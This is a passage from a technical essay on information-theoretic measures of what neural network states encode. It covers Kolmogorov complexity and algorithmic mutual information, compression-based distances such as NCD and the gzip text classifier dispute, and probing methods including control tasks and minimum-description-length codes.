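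Thompson soon had doubts about the proposal. It measures the length of the program that extracts the answer, which Thompson had confused with its running time. Thompson had also suggested that one could exclude coincidences by taking the expected value over many cases, but then found that this expected value is close to Shannon's mutual information, which Flint had already rejected.

### Levin's coding theorem and the universal distribution

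Kolmogorov complexity seems to involve no probabilities, but there is a distribution behind it. Imagine a computer that gets each bit of its program from a fair coin toss. The definition of K requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the computer can tell when it has read a complete one. It then runs a particular program p with probability 2 to the power −|p|, where |p| is the program's length. The probability that it prints x is

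m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs that print x. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) calls this the algorithmic probability of x. It is also known as the *universal distribution*, although its values add up to less than 1, because some programs never halt.

By Levin's coding theorem, K(x) equals −log₂ m(x) up to a constant. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum m(x), so K(x) is at least −log₂ m(x). For the other direction, we have to show that a string that gets a high probability from many long programs also has a short one. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the probability found for each string. Whenever the total for x passes 2⁻ᵏ for a new whole number k, we reserve a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The sum of 2^(−length) over all reserved codewords is no more than the total probability of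 all strings, so the codewords fit in one self-delimiting code. A fixed program can decode them by repeating this process, so x has a program only a constant longer than −log₂ m(x).

Substituting into the definition of algorithmic mutual information gives, up to a constant,

I(x:y) = log₂ [ m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)) ]

This is the formula for pointwise mutual information, with m as the distribution. Kolmogorov's theory therefore still uses a distribution, but a universal one.

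The universal distribution m suits someone who doesn't know where the data came from. If a program of length K(f) computes a distribution f, then m(x) is at least f(x)/2^K(f), apart from a constant factor. An observer who predicts with m therefore does at most about K(f) bits worse on any string than one who knew f from the start. But m still depends on the programming language. If changing the language changes K(x) by 1,000 bits, m(x) changes by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so for short strings choosing a language amounts to choosing starting beliefs.

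### Averaging the algorithmic value

Thompson's second doubt rests on a theorem in Grünwald and Vitányi. Let f be a computable joint distribution for two strings. Then, up to a constant,

I(X;Y) − K(f) ≤ average of I(x:y) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(f)

The average of K(x) is at least the entropy H(X), because no self-delimiting code has a shorter average length. It exceeds H(X) by at most about K(f), because a program can contain f and then use the best code for it. Applying these limits to the three terms of I(x:y) gives the lower and upper bounds on its average.

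If 10,000 nouns are each equally likely to be singular or plural, and an internal bit matches each noun's number 90% of the time, Shannon's mutual information between the two 10,000-bit strings is 5,310 bits. A program that computes this distribution, f, needs little more than the numbers 10,000 and 0.9. If K(f) is 200 bits, the average algorithmic mutual information is between 5,110 and 5,710 bits, up to the additive constant. For the distribution of natural photographs, K(f) might be enormous, and the theorem would then allow the two measures to differ widely. Grünwald and Vitányi also prove that the K(f) terms disappear if every program is given f as input, but someone must then specify the distribution again.

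### A secret key from shared information

K(x) and K(x|y) are each the length of a program, but I(x:y) is only a sum and difference of such lengths. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2017) gives it a concrete meaning. Suppose Alice has x, Bob has y, and an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other. The longest secret key they can agree on has length I(x:y), apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the strings' length.

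In their example, Alice knows a line v = au + b and Bob knows a point (c, d) on it, so d = ac + b. All the values come from a finite field with 2ⁿ elements. With n = 100, Alice and Bob each have 200 bits, but together they have only 300, because c alone determines the point once the line is known. They therefore share 100 bits. Alice sends the slope a over the public channel, Bob computes b = d − ac, and both use b as the key. An eavesdropper who hears a learns nothing about b, because the two are independent.

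The general protocol requires both parties to communicate and to know K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) in advance. Without communication, the shared information may be impossible to extract. Extraction is easy if Alice has two random strings u and v, and Bob has u and a third random string w, because each can read off u. But Gács and Körner constructed pairs for which any string that both parties could compute on their own, even with a few bits of help, is much shorter than the mutual information. Two pairs can therefore have the same three complexities but differ in how much shared information can be extracted without communication. So high mutual information between an internal state and a record of some feature doesn't imply that any part of the state represents what they share.

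### Facts that never vary

Shannon's measure gave zero for the network that had learned the strength of gravity, but the algorithmic measure does not require a fact to vary. Suppose the shortest program for the outline of a coast is 100,000 bits long, and a ship's computer stores the outline. If the coast never changes, Shannon's mutual information is zero, but K(x) − K(x|r) is close to 100,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem about averages because K(f) is also about 100,000 bits. Any program that computes a distribution concentrated on one coast must in effect contain that coast's outline.

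For gravity itself the improvement is small. The two digits of 9.8 carry at most about 7 bits, too few to distinguish from the additive constant. Mathematical truths still carry almost no information. The first million bits of π have a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits, and no string can share more than K(x) bits of information with x, up to the additive constant. A memory that stores all million bits would therefore score almost nothing on this measure, although recomputing them takes substantial work.

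Flint raised a different worry in reply to another reader who had mentioned Kolmogorov complexity. A random string has high complexity, and Flint supposed that a description of the fundamental laws of physics would too, but only the description gives an agent power over its environment. The laws may well be much simpler than the random string, which makes the problem worse. A disk that holds a copy of a million bits of static shares a million bits of information with the original, far more than a physics textbook could share with the laws of motion. Grünwald and Vitányi acknowledge that entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and both kinds of mutual information fail to distinguish meaningful information from noise.

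### An object on a 64-square grid

Suppose a container's floor is a grid of 64 squares and a computer's memory records which square an object is in. Someone who knows the grid can name the square in 6 bits, so the memory can shorten their description of the object's location by at most 6 bits, apart from the constant.

The constant can easily be larger than that. We can turn any general-purpose language into a new one in which the program "0" prints "square 37" and every old program still works with a 1 in front of it. The new language is just as general, but the complexity of "square 37" in it is 1 bit. If the object is in that square, no memory can shorten its description. Most people would call this language rigged, but the invariance theorem gives no reason to reject it.

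If the memory uses an arbitrary code for the squares, a program that reads it must also contain the code. There are 64! possible codes, so specifying one takes 296 bits, while a program can ignore the memory and name the square in 6 bits. Thompson's formula can therefore detect knowledge in a single short record only when the code is very simple.

Pooling many trials fixes this. Suppose an experimenter places the object at random 10,000 times and records the positions as one string and the memory patterns as another. The positions have a complexity of about 60,000 bits. If the memory is always right, a program that contains the code can print all the positions from the memory patterns, and after 50 trials this saves more than the 296 bits the code takes. A constant of 1,000 bits adds only 0.1 bits per trial over the 10,000 trials.

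But the pooled string is a sample, so the result depends on how the experimenter chose it. If the object was in the fifth square every time, the string of positions has a very short program and the memory shares almost no information with it. The grass detector's result also depends on the sample. Its output shares about 0.71 bits per photograph with the record of cows for 10,000 random farm photographs, but about zero for the mixed collection.

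Unlike Shannon's measure, algorithmic mutual information depends on the order of the trials. Shannon's measure gave zero bits for the pool of equal numbers of farm and beach photographs. But if all the farm photographs come first, a program can treat grass as evidence of a cow up to photograph 5,000 and as evidence against one after that. Specifying the switch takes about 13 bits plus a short instruction, so the algorithmic mutual information stays near 0.71 bits per photograph. It falls to about zero if the photographs are shuffled and no record of the order is kept.

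### Encrypted text

Suppose the shortest program for a novel is a million bits long, and someone encrypts the novel with a 128-bit key. A program of, say, 10,128 bits that contains the key and the decryption method can print the novel from the ciphertext. The ciphertext therefore shares about 99% of the novel's information, although nobody can read it without the key.

The program doesn't need to contain the key, because it can try every possible key and stop when the output is readable English. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years, but K measures only a program's length, not its running time, which was Thompson's first doubt. Limiting the running time gives other measures, which belong with information that a limited observer can use.

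In a one-time pad, by contrast, the random key is as long as the message. A program that decrypts the message would have to contain the whole key, so having the ciphertext does not shorten the description of the message, and the two share almost no information. Romashchenko and Zimand point out that if the coin tosses for a key happened to come up all zeros, Shannon's theory could not identify that particular key as useless. The algorithmic measure could, because the ciphertext would be identical to the message and their algorithmic mutual information would be at its maximum.

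### What a network can add

Processing can't increase Shannon's mutual information at all. The algorithmic version, which Levin first proved and Grünwald and Vitányi derive, has an allowance. If a program of length K(f) computes the function f, then

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f)

up to a constant. For a function such as flipping every bit, K(f) is negligible. For a neural network it could be huge. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which at 16 bits each come to 128 billion bits, and although its complexity may be lower than that, nobody knows by how much.

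The allowance can be interpreted as the information that the model's weights add to the input. When a model recites the opening chapter of a famous novel from a dozen-word prompt, its internal states share far more information with the chapter than the prompt does. This makes the algorithmic measure better suited than Shannon's to the idea that a model has stored facts. But because the allowance is billions of bits, the inequality places almost no limit on how much information a state could share with a feature of the input.

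Giving every program the weights w as free input removes the allowance, so I(f(x):y|w) exceeds I(x:y|w) by at most a constant. But the difficulty from the previous section then returns. If no two prompts give the same state, a short program can run the network on every prompt in turn until one reproduces the state. K(x|s,w), the complexity of the prompt given the state and the weights, is therefore at most a constant, which means the state contains all the prompt's information, even when the network's weights are random.

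If the weights are not given, the answer can be the opposite. A 20-token prompt, as noted earlier, takes at most 340 bits to write out. A program that recovers the prompt from the state would have to include the network or some shortcut shorter than 340 bits. If no such shortcut exists, writing out the prompt takes fewer bits. So the same state may share all of the prompt's information or almost none, depending on whether the weights are given.

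### Why no program computes K

Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string x. We could then use it to write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least m. Apart from the number m, this program has a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and Grünwald and Vitányi allow about 2 log₂ m bits to write m in self-delimiting form. For m = 10,000, the whole program is about 1,027 bits long. But it prints a string with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits, which no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K(x) for every string. If the fixed part is longer than 1,000 bits, a larger m gives the same contradiction.

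We can approximate K(x) from above. Our first estimate is the length of a program that contains x and prints it. We then run all shorter programs in stages: one step of the first, two steps of the first two, and so on. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate halts with x as its output, we lower the estimate to that program's length. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but we can never be sure that it has, because a shorter program that is still running might halt and print x. No similar method approaches K(x) from below, because we could then run both methods until their estimates met, and K would be computable.

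Mathematical proof doesn't overcome this limit. If a formal system proves only true statements and a program of q bits lists its proofs, the system can't prove that any string has a complexity much greater than q. Otherwise, for some m much greater than q, a program shorter than m bits could search the proofs for a string proved to have a complexity above m and print it, which would contradict the proof.

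### Errors in both directions

We can approach both terms of Thompson's K(x) − K(x|r) only from above, so finding shorter programs can move the estimate of the difference in either direction. Suppose the shortest known programs are 5,000 bits for x and 3,000 bits for x given r, which gives an estimate of 2,000. If someone finds a 100-bit program that prints x from r, the estimate rises to 4,900. If someone instead finds a 100-bit program that prints x on its own, that program also works when r is available, and the estimate falls to about zero.

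No computable formula can provide useful guarantees instead. Suppose g(x,r) is a computable *lower bound*, meaning it never exceeds K(x) − K(x|r). If g took arbitrarily large values, a program could search for the first pair with g(x,r) ≥ m and output x. That program would need about 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant, so K(x) could be no larger than that. But K(x) must also be at least m, and both can't be true once m is large enough. So g has a fixed ceiling, however long the strings are. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the ceiling is about 1,020 bits. By contrast, McAllester and Stratos's ceiling for Shannon's measure rises with the number of samples.

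An *upper bound* is no easier. The length of x is one, up to a constant, but any valid formula must give a value above n/2 for most pairs of long n-bit strings, even though most of those pairs share almost nothing. To see why, suppose a formula h(x,r) always gave a valid upper bound and was at most n/2 for at least half of all pairs. Each n-bit string t defines a set of pairs in which r is x with the bits flipped wherever t has a 1. By averaging over t, some t must give h ≤ n/2 for at least half of all x. A short program can find the first such t, so t has a complexity of only about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant. At least one of those x has a complexity of n − 1 or more, and a short program can recover it from r by computing t and flipping the bits back. That x and r therefore share nearly n bits, so h isn't a valid upper bound.

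An experimenter who knows how x arose can do better. If coin tosses chose the object's square in each of 10,000 trials, the record of positions is a random string of 60,000 bits, and its complexity is at least 59,980 bits with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Any program that prints the positions from the memory patterns then gives a lower bound on the information they share. If the program is 2,000 bits long, including the code for the squares, the memory shares at least 57,980 bits with the positions, or 5.8 bits per trial. The experimenter can choose the program after looking at the data because its full length is subtracted from the bound, whereas the probe bound required a probe fixed in advance. But the guarantee still depends on a probability distribution over the positions, which comes from the coin tosses.

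## Real compressors in place of the shortest program

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every file x, so researchers who want a number usually run a file compressor, such as gzip, and count the bytes in the output. A lossless compressor turns x into a (usually) shorter file from which a decompressor can restore x exactly. The compressed file, whose length is C(x), and the decompressor together make a program that prints x, so C(x) can be less than K(x) by at most about the length of the decompressor. No general method can determine how much C(x) exceeds K(x).

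### Shared bytes and a distance between files

To estimate how much information two files share, researchers compress each one alone and then compress the two joined end to end, written xy:

shared information ≈ C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)

Suppose x compresses to 1,000 bytes, y to 800 and the joined file to 1,300. The estimated mutual information is 1,000 + 800 − 1,300 = 500 bytes, because y adds only 300 bytes when compressed after x, 500 fewer than it takes alone.

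Five hundred shared bytes are a lot for two short letters and very little for two long novels, so Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, adjust for size. Their *normalised compression distance* is

NCD(x,y) = [ C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ] / max(C(x), C(y))

which is (1,300 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.5 in the example. A distance near 0 means that one file supplies nearly everything in the other, and a distance near 1 means that joining them saves nothing. The method needs no information about the subject matter. From the distances between 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music, Cilibrasi and Vitányi recovered the three genres with six errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Cilibrasi and Vitányi mention that their distances often lay between 0.85 and 1.2, so the differences that separated the groups were small.

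*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes the NCD as a family of distances, one for each compressor. The choice matters because the estimate subtracts upper bounds, so a better compressor can move it either way. In this invented example, the second and third compressors both beat the first on every file:

| Compressor | C(x) | C(y) | C(xy) | Shared bytes | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
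| First | 1,000 | 800 | 1,300 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Second | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Third | 900 | 700 | 900 | 700 | 0.22 |

The first compressor had to store common English words when it compressed x and then reused them for y, so it counted ordinary English as shared information. The second might have a dictionary of those words built in. The third might have detected that y is a simple transformation of x. Cilibrasi and Vitányi accept that better compression could move the NCD away from its ideal value, although they had not noticed this in their experiments.

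A small distance also doesn't show which feature the files share. *Context Steering* (2025) modifies the method to amplify whatever distinguishes a set of classes, but someone has to choose the classes first.

### Files longer than the compressor's window

A file and its exact copy should have a distance of about 0, because a short instruction can repeat the file. But gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats. If x is 100 kilobytes of random data, the second copy in xx is too far from the first for gzip to match them, so C(xx) is about 200 kilobytes and the distance is about 1. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* reports a similar result for real text, with a gzip distance of 0.97 between a text of about 39,000 words and itself. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) analyses such errors for gzip, bzip2 and PPMZ, and advises users to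 check that their objects fit the compressor's window.

Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, measured the practical effect by assigning 500 malicious Android apps to four families, matching each app to the nearest of four reference files, one per family. The compressor lzma got 59.7% right and bzip2 only 29.8%, not much better than guessing. On files smaller than 200 kilobytes, bzip2 rose to 89.7%, ahead of lzma at 75.9%. But zlib, which uses the same algorithm as gzip, reached only 37.9% even on the small files, so the window was not its only problem. A large distance alone therefore does not show whether the files share nothing or the compressor failed to detect what they share.

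### Regularities outside the compressor's repertoire

Gzip cannot find the short program that generates the digits of π, so it can do little more than store each digit in fewer bits. It also finds no repeats between a novel and its encrypted copy, so a gzip-based estimate of their shared information is close to zero.

Gzip also fails to detect much simpler transformations. It searches for identical sequences of bytes, and it finds few between the raw pixel values of a photograph and those of its negative.

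This is a serious problem for studying internal states, because a system can use any code. Suppose the computer in Flint's container records which of eight places an object is in, over 10,000 random trials. One file lists the true places as letters from A to H, and another lists the memory patterns as digits from 0 to 7. Each file compresses to about 3,750 bytes. Joined end to end, they compress to about 7,500, so the estimate of shared information is zero, even if the memory is always right.

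If the experimenter interleaves the files instead (A5C2H0...), a compressor that predicts each byte from the one before it soon learns that 5 always follows A. The interleaved file then compresses to about 3,750 bytes, which gives the correct estimate of 3 bits per trial. Unlike mutual information, the compression-based estimate depends on the code and even on the order of the bytes.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, defends the use of compressors by assuming that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no complicated mathematical constructs such as π. K(x) is then not much smaller than C(x). The assumption is plausible for music and genomes. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) adds that standard compressors are unlikely to give reasonable estimates for systems with high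 computational capacity. A deep network is such a system. Its activations result from billions of arithmetic operations on the input, so Vitányi's assumption seems weakest for activations, the data a researcher would need to compress.

### Activations as bytes

The order in which a researcher writes out activations affects which patterns gzip can find, even when the network is the same. A state of 4,096 activations at four bytes each takes 16 kilobytes, so gzip's 32-kilobyte window holds only two states if they are written one after another. If the researcher instead writes all the values of the first neuron, then all those of the second, the window holds 8,192 values of one neuron.

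Rounding matters even more. Suppose two lists of activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each entry in the second is 0.001 higher than the corresponding entry in the first. Either list determines the other. At five decimal places, 0.73142 in the first list corresponds to 0.73242 in the second, so corresponding entries never match and gzip finds mostly accidental repeats. At one decimal place, 99% of the entries match, and gzip can copy long stretches of the first list. Changing only the number of decimal places moves the estimate from almost no shared information to almost complete overlap, much as bin width shaped the curves in the information-bottleneck dispute.

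When a reader suggested zipping the embeddings of language models, Raschka (2023) was sceptical because the embeddings of similar texts have different digits after the decimal point. He expected ordinary geometric distances to work much better. He did not test this, but the example of the two lists supports it.

### Sorting news with gzip

The best-known recent use of the NCD is a text classifier. In *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used gzip to compute the NCD between each test document and every labelled training document, then predicted the most common label among the two nearest. The method correctly classified 93.7% of test documents from AG News, a standard set of news articles, compared with 94.4% for BERT. They also reported that it beat BERT on all five data sets that were unlike BERT's training text, four of them in low-resource languages.

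The scoring was too generous because, when two neighbours with different labels tied, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Sinai (2023), in *gzip knn*, credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the accuracy with ties broken at random.

| News in | gzip, as reported | gzip, random tie-breaking | BERT |
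|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi | 90.5% | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Swahili | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% |

A fourth data set, in Filipino, appeared to have identical training and test examples. According to a discussion on Hugging Face, the site that hosted the data set, a bug in the loading script caused this and has since been fixed.

Jiang, who posts as bazingagin, replied that the paper's appendix had documented the tie-breaking rule, but agreed that reporting only the best case was unfair. With random tie-breaking and full training data, gzip came first only on SogouNews, a large Chinese data set. Jiang still found that gzip beat the neural methods on four of the five unfamiliar data sets when given five labelled examples per class.

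Opitz's comparison with much simpler methods is more informative. One method, which just counts the longer words two documents share, averaged 74.4% across seven data sets, compared with gzip's 73.0%. A linear classifier trained on word counts averaged 87.8%, close to BERT's 88.1%, and beat gzip in every test with five examples per class. Gzip was probably detecting mostly repeated words.

Classification is also a lenient test of the NCD. A nearest-neighbour method uses only the order of the distances, and researchers can measure how often it fails on labelled test documents, but they have no such check on an estimate of how many bits a state shares with a feature.

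### Very short strings

On short strings, gzip's overhead can exceed the space it saves. In one of Jiang's examples, it turns a 53-character sentence about a flying robot into 72 bytes, partly because every gzip file includes at least 18 bytes of header and checks. Joining a second sentence about robots to this one gives 122 bytes, and joining it to a sentence about swimming gives 130, so only 8 bytes separate the related pair from the unrelated one.

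Hector Zenil and colleagues developed the *coding-theorem method* for such cases. The method, described in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), runs a large number of small Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. Mathematicians know the longest time that machines of these sizes can run before halting, so the researchers can stop any machine that runs longer. They count how often each string appears as output and take −log₂ of its frequency. A string printed by one in 1,000 of the halting machines gets an estimate of about 10 bits. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) reports that two strings of length 12 never appeared, even with billions of machines, and that the researchers gave them the highest value found plus 1.

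For longer strings, the *block decomposition method* cuts the string into short blocks and adds up their estimates. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) gives the formula

Σ [ K(p) + log₂ n_p ]

where the sum runs over the different blocks p, K(p) is the coding-theorem estimate and n_p is the number of times the block occurs. If a 12-bit block has an estimate of 30 bits, ten copies of it in a row get 30 + 3.3 bits instead of 300.

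Unlike the length of a compressed file, this total is not always an upper bound on K. For a shuffled sequence of 1,000 copies each of two such blocks, the formula gives 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 bits. The formula omits the information needed to specify the order of the blocks, which is almost 2,000 bits for nearly all possible orders.

Vitányi criticised the coding-theorem method. Levin's theorem equates K(x) with −log₂ m(x) only up to a constant, which the experiments ignore. Vitányi argues that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, because it includes a program for decoding a complicated code, while the complexities in the experiments are probably below 20 bits. He also found that the probabilities in one published formula add up to infinity. He considers the method suggestive but impossible to prove correct.

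The developers' best evidence against this is an experiment in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012). They joined strings with similar estimates into files long enough to compress, and the files made from strings with higher estimates compressed less. This supports the method's ranking of strings, but it doesn't answer Vitányi's objection about the number of bits. Estimating shared information requires the number of bits because the calculation adds and subtracts them.

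### Language models as compressors

*Arithmetic coding* uses a language model's next-token probabilities to compress text. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the length of the compressed text is roughly the model's total log loss on it, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains.

In 2024 Delétang and colleagues showed that Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla could compress text and images significantly better than the leading conventional algorithms, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) recounts. They also sketched a way to turn a compressor into a language model. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls that construction heuristic and proves a formal equivalence between good models and good monotone compressors. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes large language models as by far the most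 effective compressors of language. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress text for the computation they use.

With such a compressor, the estimate of shared information takes a familiar form:

C(x) + C(y) − C(xy) ≈ log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

When the compressor is a language model, the estimate of shared information is pointwise mutual information under the model's own distribution, so choosing the model also means choosing a distribution. A language model can find connections that gzip misses. One that handles English and French well can use a novel to predict its translation, which was one of Kolmogorov's examples, while gzip would match little beyond the names. But if the model has memorised a poem, it predicts the poem almost perfectly with or without a copy in its context, so two identical copies appear to share almost no information.

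A bound on K(x) has to include the model's size, because a program that prints x from the compressed file must contain the model. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) notes that decompression works only with the identical model and settings. Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 gigabytes. If it shrank text to 10% of its size and gzip shrank it to 32%, the savings over gzip would exceed the model's size only after about 73 gigabytes of text.

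Including the model's size when estimating shared information gives an absurd answer. Adding 16 gigabytes to each of C(x), C(y) and C(xy) increases C(x) + C(y) − C(xy) by 16 gigabytes, so any two files would appear to share at least that much. A better approach is to treat the model as given and report the value relative to it. Compressors that build their predictions only from the symbols already sent avoid the issue, since the receiver can rebuild the same predictions.

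### A computable measure, chosen openly

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2010), Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf use algorithmic mutual information to infer causal links between individual objects. They discuss replacing K with a computable complexity measure and compare this to ordinary statistics. Data alone can't settle whether two variables are independent, so statisticians use practical tests that rest on assumptions about the distribution. Similarly, under this approach, whether two files are independent depends on the chosen measure.

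With repeated trials, an experimenter can use any compressor to test whether the states carry information about the feature. They interleave the record of the feature with the record of the states, compress the result and note its length. Then they shuffle the states among the trials 999 times and compress each version. If the trials are independent and the states are unrelated to the feature, the true pairing has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of compressing better than all the shuffled ones. If it does compress better than all of them, that is strong evidence that the states carry some such information, even if the compressor is poor. The test doesn't establish how many bits they share, and a negative result may mean only that the compressor could not detect the pattern.

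## Measuring a representation by the code length of its labels

A trained probe can replace a file compressor. Its probabilities give each label a code length, as a language model's probabilities do for text, and it can learn from activations that gzip cannot compress. But a strong probe may learn much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether high accuracy shows that a state encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task from its labels. If every state identifies its word, a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

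### Random tags for words

To measure this kind of memorising, Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks*. They took a corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags and gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog" might become a preposition and "the" an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recover the word from the state and memorise its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

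The states came from ELMo, a language model with one layer that encodes each word alone and two that take the sentence into account. These are the results for the first of the two contextual layers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

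The largest probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, a probe with one large hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there can rely on word identity.

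However, selectivity does not measure a difference in information. A random tag is a function of the word, so a state that identifies the word carries all the information about its random tag. In the probe bound, H(Z|S) is zero for the control task, and the whole cross-entropy comes from the probe's imperfect predictions. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on a control task can be attributed to the probe alone.

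Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared control tasks with *control functions*, which keep the real labels and randomise the states instead. They showed that, if both methods use cross-entropy, each estimates I(Z;S) with an error that is essentially a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the states, which is false when each word has a fixed tag. They also trained probes in over 10,000 configurations and found rank correlations between the two criteria of only 0.09 to 0.16, out of a possible 1. They reported that the criteria "highly agree" and called the correlations strong because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion agreed no better.

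Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, but some recent controls work differently. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a parity task, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Because patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

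These are good checks that a score doesn't come from position alone. They don't measure memorising, because no probe, however large, can reliably predict shuffled labels on held-out examples.

### Paying for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits a sender who has the states and their labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the states. If both already had the same trained probe, this would take about as many bits as the probe's total log loss. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender must also use bits to convey it, directly or indirectly. A probe that memorises thousands of random tags therefore adds many bits to the total.

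The method comes from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), which applied it to whole image classifiers. The obvious scheme, a *two-part code*, sends the weights and then the labels. At 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to send, whereas the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take only 166,000 bits to send without a model.

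A *variational code* saves bits by sending the weights imprecisely. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and the sender chooses a second distribution β, concentrated on weights that predict well. The code length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + average over β of the total log loss

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits instead of 32. Greater uncertainty would reduce the number of bits but might make the predictions worse, so the sender trains β to minimise the sum.

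A *prequential* or *online code* never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the random seed. The sender transmits the first block of labels with a uniform code, and both parties train the same probe on it. The sender then uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With M possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the length is

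L = t₁ log₂ M + Σ (log loss on each later block of the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose a feature has two equally likely values and the sender has 1,600 labels. In state A, one activation indicates the feature clearly. In state B, the same information is spread over a complicated pattern. The middle columns give the average log loss per label.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Loss, state A | Loss, state B | Bits, state A | Bits, state B |
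|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.20 | 0.95 | 20 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.12 | 0.80 | 24 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.10 | 0.50 | 40 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | | | 264 | 635 |

Both final probes might classify 99% of new examples correctly, so accuracy would not distinguish the two states. The code for B is 2.4 times as long because its probe needs more examples to learn the pattern.

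We can also split the total code length to find how much comes from learning the probe. If both parties had known the final probe from the start, the labels would have taken 0.10 bits each, or 160 bits. Learning the probe accounts for the remaining 104 bits for A and 475 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same split to estimate a trained model's description length as the area between the learning curve and its final level.

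Variational and online codes can give very different lengths. The 60,000 training labels of MNIST take 199 kilobits to encode without a model. Blier and Ollivier got 22.2 kilobits with their best variational code and 4.1 kilobits with their best online code, and they could not fully explain the gap.

### Code lengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov returned to ELMo and the random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives code lengths in kilobits for about 950,000 labels. Layer 0 encodes each word without its context.

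| Layer and labels | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, real tags | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| Layer 0, random tags | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| Layer 1, real tags | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| Layer 1, random tags | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| Layer 2, real tags | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| Layer 2, random tags | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

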